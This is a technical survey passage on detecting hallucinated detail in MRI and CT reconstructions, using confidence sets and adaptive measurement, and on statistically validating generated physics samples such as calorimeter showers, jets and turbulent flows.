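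The researchers tried this on simulated MRI scans that kept about an eighth of the usual data. They added and removed blood vessels, replaced a ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity in the brain) and inserted a cyst, and the edited images looked realistic. A standard reconstruction network then returned nearly the same picture for the edited scans as for the originals, without the changes, so it would have missed that cyst in a patient. A larger mass looked very different after the third step, so the scan did contain information about it.

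In the satellite images, the low-resolution data could not show whether certain buildings were in good condition. But the method could only blur a group of houses, not make it disappear, so a reconstruction that fits the data must show something similar there.

Pasting requires a linear measuring process that the user knows exactly, but Kc and colleagues point out that developers often lack full details of the scanner. The user must also think of the right detail to test and judge by eye whether the result is realistic. Iagaru and colleagues do not report having radiologists assess their edited scans.

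### Confidence sets for computed tomography

A CT scanner sends X-rays through an object from many angles and counts the photons that arrive. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (Gätzner and Kirschner, 2026) uses these counts to build a set of images that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

They assume the counts follow the standard physical model. If a ray leaves the X-ray source with intensity I₀ and the object's absorption along its path adds up to a, the expected count is I₀ · e^(−a), and the actual count varies around it according to a Poisson distribution. For any candidate image x, this model gives the probability of the recorded counts. The misfit L(x) is the negative logarithm of that probability, so L is high when the recorded counts would be unlikely if x were the true image.

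The threshold comes from a series of predictions. A program makes a reconstruction from the first 10 angles and uses it to predict the counts at the 11th. It then updates the reconstruction and predicts the 12th, and so on up to the 200th. The sum of the misfits of these 190 predictions is β. The confidence set contains every image with

L(x) ≤ β + log(1/δ),

where L(x) covers the same 190 angles and δ is the permitted risk of excluding the true image. For δ = 0.05, the last term is about 3.0.

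The guarantee follows from a bound on a running product of ratios, one for each angle. Each ratio is the predicted probability of the measured counts divided by their probability under the true image. If the physical model is correct, the expected value of the product stays at 1 throughout the scan, whatever method made the predictions. The chance that the product ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, and the true image leaves the set only if the product reaches 20.

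The guarantee therefore holds for each object, not just on average over many patients, and the operator can stop the scan at any time without invalidating it. It holds even if the reconstructions are poor, because poor predictions raise β, which makes the set larger and less useful but no less likely to contain the truth.

The guarantee limits how often the set wrongly excludes the true image, but not how many false images it includes. An image that differs from the true one only in the null space predicts the same counts, so it has the same L and is in the set whenever the true image is. For δ = 0.05, the set therefore includes such a hallucination at least 95% of the time.

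False images that do affect the counts can also pass if β is high, because an image can then fit the counts much worse than the true image does and still be in the set. On scans of computer chips at the highest X-ray intensity, β exceeded the true image's misfit by about 44,000 when a diffusion model made the predictions, and by about 1.6 million with filtered back-projection, a classical reconstruction formula.

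The sets were still sensitive to some errors. Gätzner and Kirschner simulated scans of lungs, chips and composite materials, and the sets excluded the true image no more than the permitted 5% of the time. At high intensity, the diffusion model's sets usually excluded a copy of the true image rotated by one degree, while the sets based on filtered back-projection often included copies rotated by more than four degrees.

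They also checked reconstructions from a diffusion model and found that those outside the set were, on average, further from the true image. But they counted only reconstructions outside the set as hallucinations, so this test could not reveal hallucinations inside it. They acknowledge that an image in the set may still contain false detail.

### Adding less false detail

Other researchers try to prevent hallucinations during reconstruction. Jin and colleagues call visible artefacts Type I hallucinations and natural-looking false details Type II, and trace both partly to the way diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) works. The diffusion model first changes the image based on what images usually look like, and only then does a correction step compare the result with the measured data y. A false detail that has little effect on the measurement can therefore remain after every correction.

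Their method, Robust Prior Update, changes the proposal but not the correction towards y. It first shifts the image a short distance in the direction opposite to the diffusion model's next change. The model makes its proposal from that point, and the program applies the proposed change to the unshifted image. This is meant to make the proposal depend less on the exact starting point.

Jin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs of faces with a large square missing. Three readers compared each result with the one from ordinary DPS. When they could also see the true photograph, a majority preferred the new method for 102 faces and DPS for 10, with no majority for either in the other 888. For blurred faces, the result depended heavily on whether readers saw the truth:

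| Task | Preferred new method / DPS, truth hidden | Preferred new method / DPS, truth shown |
|---|---|---|
| Missing square | 68 / 6 | 102 / 10 |
| Gaussian blur | 7 / 6 | 25 / 4 |
| Motion blur | 2 / 4 | 23 / 5 |

Type II errors would produce this pattern, because a viewer cannot tell when a natural-looking mouth is the wrong one. The improvement is real but small, since more than 88% of comparisons in every test had no majority preference. On a broader set of blurred photographs, the new method won 8 comparisons and lost 3, which could easily be chance. Jin and colleagues say the method is not a detector and does not label any image as hallucinated.

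*Beyond Best-of-k* (2026) describes a sampler that develops several reconstructions and uses the diffusion model to choose among those that fit the measured data y. This can remove implausible images. But if two plausible images fit equally well, the sampler favors the kind that is more common in the training data, so it would tend to discard an image that shows a rare disease.

### When to measure again

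When two realistic images both fit the measured data y but differ in an important detail, even a better detector can only estimate which image is more typical, so the user needs more measurements to settle the difference. If the output conflicts with y, the existing data are enough to reject it, and the user can try another reconstruction method before scanning again.

The new measurement has to distinguish the remaining candidates. Jin, Li and Li (2026), in *Measurement Geometry and Design for Trustworthy Generative Inverse Problems*, express this as a number, α. Consider every small change u of length 1 that keeps the image plausible. Then α is the smallest response ‖Au‖ that any of these changes produces in the measurement. If the reconstruction differs from the truth only by such a change, then under their assumptions

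error ≤ 2‖n‖ / α,

where ‖n‖ is the size of the noise. The result applies only near the true image, and it leaves out any error from the program failing to find the best fit.

In the two-pixel example, the change that matters is (1, −1)/√2. It does not affect the sum, so α is 0 and the formula gives no limit on the error. Repeating the sum measurement leaves α at 0, and repetition helps only when noise hides the difference. Measuring the first pixel by itself raises α to about 0.71, which limits the error to about 2.8 times the noise.

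One of their experiments shows the same problem in handwritten digits. When the program received only every fourth row of pixels, it reconstructed a 9 as a convincing 7 that matched those rows. A row would distinguish the two digits only if they differed along it, for example where one has a stroke that the other lacks.

Jin, Li and Li use this idea to plan scans. A diffusion model generates several reconstructions from a coarse first measurement, and a program picks the additional MRI lines or CT angles that best separate them. On MRI data, this gave better reconstructions than strong standard patterns with the same number of lines. They did not compare it with patterns that a network learns from training scans. If the diffusion model never generates a patient's rare tumour, the program may not pick the lines that would reveal it, because it selects lines only by how the reconstructions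 differ.

Other recent work also adapts the scan to the patient. *Anatomical Token Uncertainty for Transformer-Guided Active MRI Acquisition* (2026) chooses the next measurements where a network's predictions are most uncertain. *Learning Where and How Much to Sample* (2026) divides a fixed number of measurements unevenly among the slices of a scan.

Taking more measurements lengthens the scan and, in CT, increases the radiation dose. Gätzner and Kirschner note that CT protocols use fixed, high doses partly because operators have no measure of confidence to help them decide when to stop. When a second scan is impossible, the program can still show several different reconstructions that fit the data, so that a doctor can see what remains uncertain.

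## How are whole sets of generated samples validated in physics?

A calorimeter is a block of dense material that measures a particle's energy by stopping it. The particle sets off a shower of secondary particles. Two photons with the same energy produce different showers, so there is no single correct shower to compare a generated one with. Physicists use large sets of simulated showers to estimate how often a detector will respond in a particular way, which requires the whole set to have the right distribution.

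Suppose one photon in 1,000 leaks energy out of the back of the calorimeter, and a generative model produces such showers twice as often. Each leaking shower is physically possible, so an expert would find nothing wrong with it. But anyone who used the generated set to estimate the leakage rate would get double the true value. Turbulence researchers have the same concern, because a tiny disturbance can change a flow completely without changing its statistics. Forecasters who use ensembles such as those from SEEDS share this concern.

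In a review for VERaiPHY, a series on validating machine learning in physics, Diefenbacher and colleagues consider the uncertainty of a single sample largely meaningless in fast simulation. They contrast this with text generation, where someone who asks a language model one question needs a confidence score for that answer.

They also point out that no model matches the true distribution exactly, so any test will detect a difference given enough samples. A useful test measures how large the differences are and where they occur. They recommend combining physical checks, classifiers and distances between distributions, and comparing the model's output with reference samples it did not train on.

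### Physical observables

Physicists usually start by plotting histograms of some quantity, such as the total energy in a particle shower, for the generated and reference sets. A χ² test adds up the differences between the two histograms in each bin, relative to the random variation expected there. The result depends on the bin widths and the number of samples, so the test works best for ranking several models against the same reference. Physicists also check that each event conserves energy and momentum, which can catch a model that gets the averages right but violates these laws in individual events.

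Plotting a separate histogram for each quantity doesn't show whether the quantities are correlated correctly. For example, a shower that starts late leaves little energy in the front of the calorimeter and more at the back. If a model generated the right distributions of front and back energies but paired them at random, both histograms would still be correct. A two-dimensional plot of front energy against back energy would show the fault, but a shower recorded in 40,500 cells has about 820 million pairs of cells, too many to inspect this way, and some faults involve three or more quantities.

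### Distances between distributions

*Evaluating generative models in high energy physics* (2022) introduced two distances that compare many quantities together. Both start from physical features that experts choose for each event. The Fréchet physics distance treats each set as a Gaussian and compares their means and spreads. For one feature, its square is

d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each set. Suppose half of the true values are −1 and half are +1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A model that produces an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect distance of 0, even though it fills the gap between the two true values.

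The kernel physics distance avoids the Gaussian assumption. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = ⟨k(x, x′)⟩ + ⟨k(y, y′)⟩ − 2⟨k(x, y)⟩,

where x and x′ are true events, y and y′ are generated events, and the brackets denote averages over pairs. The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is close to 1 for nearly identical events and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose the true events are split equally between two distant clusters, but the model generates events only in the first. Two true events share a cluster half the time, two generated events always share one, and a true and a generated event share one half the time. The score is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the model generated events equally in both clusters, the score would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

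Now suppose the second cluster contains only 0.1% of the true events. A model that omits it has an MMD² of 0.000002. A single score for the whole distribution can therefore look good despite a serious local fault, such as missing the rare events a physicist may be looking for.

The 2022 paper found the Fréchet distance extremely sensitive to the distortions it expected from generative models, but recommended using it with the kernel distance and a separate comparison of each feature. Diefenbacher and colleagues consider the kernel distance easier to interpret, because statisticians know how much it varies by chance and can calculate a p-value.

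### Classifier weights

A classifier can show where a model goes wrong. Physicists train a network on equal numbers of true and generated events to output C(x), the probability that event x is a true one. At each x, standard training minimises

−p_data(x) · log C(x) − p_gen(x) · log(1 − C(x)),

where p_data and p_gen are the true and generated densities. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives p_data/C = p_gen/(1 − C), and therefore

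w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x)) = p_data(x) / p_gen(x).

If C is 0.2 in some region, then 20 of every 100 events there are true and 80 are generated. The weight w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the model produces such events four times too often. Where C is 0.8, w is 4, and the model produces only a quarter as many events as it should. These weights are learned estimates, whereas lattice physicists can calculate theirs exactly from a known action.

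For a good model, the weights cluster tightly around 1. Diefenbacher and colleagues suggest examining the events with extreme weights to find what they have in common. They also calculate the weights for true events, which matters because a region the model never reaches contains no generated events to examine.

The classifier's AUROC summarises the comparison. The best value here is 0.5, which means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart. Like the distances, the AUROC can hide a local fault. If a model omitted 0.1% of the true events and was otherwise perfect, even an ideal classifier would have an AUROC of only 0.5005. The omitted events would have enormous weights, but the classifier would have few examples from which to learn them.

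An AUROC near 0.5 can also mean that the classifier is too weak. One check is to weight each generated event by w(x) and compare the resulting histograms with the true ones. The classifier is unreliable if the histograms disagree, but it may still have missed a faulty correlation even if they agree.

*CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) used all three approaches to compare 31 generative models of calorimeter showers. It applied the same tests to every model, using the same reference showers from Geant4, the standard physics-based simulator. The four datasets ranged from 368 to 40,500 cells per shower, and each had separate files for training and evaluation. In the smallest dataset, each photon file held 121,000 showers.

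### NPLM and a test on particle jets

An AUROC slightly above 0.5 could be due to chance. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, address this with the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), a method that physicists first developed to search collider data for unknown phenomena. It describes the density q of the tested sample as a distortion of the reference density p_R:

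q(x) = e^(f(x)) · p_R(x)

A classifier learns f, which is 0 wherever the two densities agree. If the reference is the true distribution, f is −log w. The method combines the values of f into one number, t, which grows as the sample departs from the reference. The researchers repeat the test on samples from the reference itself to find out how large t can be by chance, and they express the result as a Z-score. A Z of 3 means that about one in 740 samples from the reference would look at least this different.

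They applied NPLM to FlowSim, a fast generator of jets, the sprays of particles that proton collisions produce. Sixteen quantities describe each jet. The table shows the median Z-score over 40 tests at each sample size, with a million events as the reference.

| Events tested | Conventional simulation as reference | FlowSim as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
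| 20,000 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 50,000 | 3.82 | 3.52 |
| 100,000 | 7.08 | 6.47 |
| 200,000 | 11.82 | 11.15 |

FlowSim was equally inaccurate in every row. Larger samples have less random variation, so the same faults are easier to detect. A pass at 5,000 events therefore shows only that the faults are too small to detect with a sample of that size.

Cappelli and colleagues estimate that the Z-score stays below 3 up to about 40,000 events. They treat such figures as an upper limit on how many events someone can generate before the faults become apparent. The limit is a rough guide, because the effect of a fault depends on the measurement. A physicist who uses only the well-modelled quantities could safely generate more events, while one who studies a badly modelled region might get a wrong answer with fewer.

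The largest Z-scores are also approximate. With 200 reference samples, the smallest p-value obtainable by counting is 1/201, or a Z of about 2.6. Higher Z-scores rely on a χ² curve fitted to the 200 results. The researchers checked that the curve fits well but do not yet understand why.

NPLM can also locate the faults. In a test with artificial four-dimensional data, the researchers picked out the 1% of generated points with the highest classifier scores. These points lay mostly in the tails of the distribution for a poorly trained model, but were spread more evenly for a better one, as chance fluctuations would be. But NPLM builds f from broad, smooth bumps, so it may be less sensitive to very narrow faults.

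### How many events a model is worth

Fast simulation saves time only if physicists can train a model on a small sample and then generate a much larger one. This raises the question of whether the extra events contain any information that the training sample lacks. Physicists call the gain amplification and measure it by the factor

G = n_equiv / n_train,

where n_train is the number of training events and n_equiv is the number of true events that would describe the distribution as accurately as unlimited output from the model.

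Amplification is possible because a model adds assumptions to the data. Diefenbacher and colleagues give the example of ten points drawn from a parabola. A parabola fitted to the points locates the minimum much better than the lowest point does. The assumption built into a neural network is weaker, roughly that the distribution is smooth.

In *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025) work through a simple case. The true distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The "model" knows the shape and the width, and estimates only the mean from 1,000 training events. The task is to find the share of events between 0 and 0.5, which is really 19.1%. The expected squared error is

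0.155/n_gen + 0.0022/n_train,

where n_gen is the number of generated events. The first term is random variation, which falls as the model generates more. The second comes from the error in the estimated mean, and generating more events does not reduce it.

Counting the 1,000 training events gives the share to within about 1.2 percentage points. Counting unlimited generated events gives it to within about 0.15 points. Matching that accuracy would take about 70,000 true events, so G is about 70. Generating more than about 70,000 events improves the estimate little, because the model's own error remains. With seven million generated events, the random variation would be only 0.015 points, so a physicist who calculated the uncertainty from the number of events alone would understate it tenfold.

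Neural networks gain far less, because they do not know the true formula. *GANplifying Event Samples* (2020) found that generating many more events than the training set contains can be useful, but that each carries less information than a training event. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) reports that, for a GAN trained on 100 events, the first 100 generated events were worth 100 training events, but the next 900 were worth only 100 more. The total levelled off just below 300.

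Measuring G directly requires the true distribution or a very large reference set, and a fast simulator is meant to avoid the need to produce such a set. Bahl and colleagues instead train a Bayesian network or several separate networks, and use the spread of the outputs to estimate the model's error. On artificial ring-shaped data in two dimensions, this method estimated G at about 7, reasonably close to the true value. In four dimensions, it estimated 2.8, but the true value was 1.3. The spread can be too small because networks of the same design may share a fault. For simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks, Bahl and colleagues conclude that amplification is already possible, but only in certain regions of the data.

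G also depends on how one measures accuracy. In the NPLM experiments, a four-dimensional model trained on 500,000 events reached a Z-score of 3 with only about 15,000 generated events. At the level of detail that NPLM tests, the model was therefore probably worth fewer events than it had trained on, even if it could still improve some averages.

*An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) derives a bound for the case where the model adds no helpful assumptions. Diefenbacher and colleagues summarize the bound as n_equiv reaching at most about n_train^1.5, and only at the resolution that the training data support. A model trained on 10,000 events could then generate a sample equivalent to up to a million true events, but only in a histogram with about 100 bins, whereas a million true events would justify about 1,000 bins.

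Generating more samples cannot recover a feature too fine for the training data to show. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore accept amplification for well-understood simulations but not for experimental measurements, which may contain unknown features. The gain from amplification can also disappear if the analysis already uses the right assumptions. For example, fitting a parabola to points generated by a model trained on the original ten points would be no better than fitting it to those ten.

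### What a generated turbulent flow must reproduce

Turbulence contains eddies of many sizes, and the energy spectrum shows how much energy each size carries. Many studies validate generated flows by their spectra or by their average error at each point. In *Generative AI in Turbulence*, Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026) argue that neither measure is enough. The error at each point mostly reflects the large eddies, which carry most of the energy. The spectrum covers every size but leaves out rare, violent fluctuations.

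To measure these fluctuations, researchers take the difference in velocity between two points a distance r apart, δv = v(x + r) − v(x), and average its powers. These averages are the structure functions S_p(r) = ⟨|δv|^p⟩. The flatness compares two of them:

F(r) = S₄(r) / S₂(r)²

A Gaussian has a flatness of 3. If 99% of the differences have size 1 and 1% have size 10, then S₂ is 1.99, S₄ is 100.99 and the flatness is about 25.5. In real three-dimensional turbulence, the flatness rises as r shrinks, and the acceleration of the fluid can reach 50 to 60 standard deviations. A random Gaussian field can have exactly the right spectrum and contain none of these extreme values. Biferale and Buzzicotti suggest such fields as one baseline that a generative model should beat.

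They group the tests as follows. They consider the first group necessary but not sufficient, the second necessary, and the third and fourth desirable where the data allow them.

| Group | Examples | What the tests assess |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order statistics | Energy spectrum, average velocity profile | Average energy and flow |
| High-order statistics | Structure functions, flatness, tails of distributions | Bursts and extreme events |
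| Dynamics and conservation | Equation residual, energy flow between eddy sizes | Agreement with the governing equations |
| Geometry | Shape, alignment and clustering of vortices | Spatial organisation |
| Generative behaviour | Memorisation, calibrated uncertainty, rare events | Variety and reliability of the set |

A narrower test can leave much unchecked. In *Comparison of Generative Learning Methods as Turbulence Surrogates*, Drygala, Ross and colleagues (2024) trained a GAN and a diffusion model on simulated flow past a cylinder, then compared 5,000 generated snapshots from each with 5,000 simulated ones. Both models closely matched the mean and variance of the velocity fluctuations near the cylinder, but underestimated the strongest fluctuations far downstream. The comparison did not include structure functions or flatness. The researchers also trained the diffusion model on all 100,000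 images in the dataset, apparently including the ones in the comparison, so the comparison could not show whether its flows were new or memorised.

Biferale and Buzzicotti warn that even separate test images may not be independent, because neighbouring snapshots of a flow are nearly identical. They recommend taking test data from another simulation or from a distant enough time.

Some models have passed stricter tests. *Guided Unconditional and Conditional Generative Models for Super-Resolution and Inference* (Suresh Babu, Sadam and Lermusiaux, 2025) compared four diffusion models that fill in missing detail in simulated two-dimensional ocean and atmospheric turbulence. One produced unphysical fields, and another, diffusion posterior sampling, blurred the fine detail. The other two, which were trained specifically for the task, reproduced the turbulence statistics, including the tails of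 the distributions.

Biferale and Buzzicotti also describe a diffusion model they helped develop, which generates the paths of single particles in three-dimensional turbulence. It reproduced the structure functions and the bursts, and it generated extreme events stronger than any in its training data, while the tails of its distributions remained statistically consistent. But a particle's path contains far less data than a whole flow, and they say no one can yet satisfactorily generate the billions of grid points of a moderately turbulent three-dimensional flow without solving the equations.

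### What the reference simulations pay for

Validating a distribution requires many reference simulations, but physicists only need to run them once. The CaloChallenge, for example, used the same evaluation showers for every model on a given dataset. If NPLM uses the true distribution as its reference, the range of results it would give by chance can also be reused for any new model at the same sample size.

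As with spot checks, validation takes less effort per event as the model generates more, but this helps only while the extra events are accurate enough to be useful. FlowSim's faults were already clear at 50,000 events in the table. The reference can also be imperfect. FlowSim learned from a simplified detector simulation rather than from Geant4, so even a perfect score would only have shown that it reproduced the simplified version.

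The result also applies only to the conditions tested. In the smallest CaloChallenge dataset, all the photons travelled along lines from the centre of the detector, so the results provide little evidence about photons that enter at other angles. Each evaluation file had 10,000 photons at each of the lower energies but only 1,000 at the highest, which makes faults there harder to detect. For turbulence, Biferale and Buzzicotti ask for separate tests whenever the shape, the driving force or the Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent a flow is) goes beyond the training data. An engineer who generates flows around new wing shapes would therefore need new reference simulations.

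Even within the tested conditions, a good result does not show that any particular event is valid, because a few impossible events hardly affect the statistics. Conversely, where w is 0.25, three out of four generated events are surplus, but each may be physically possible. A physicist can correct the total by discarding three quarters of them at random, since no particular event can be identified as surplus.
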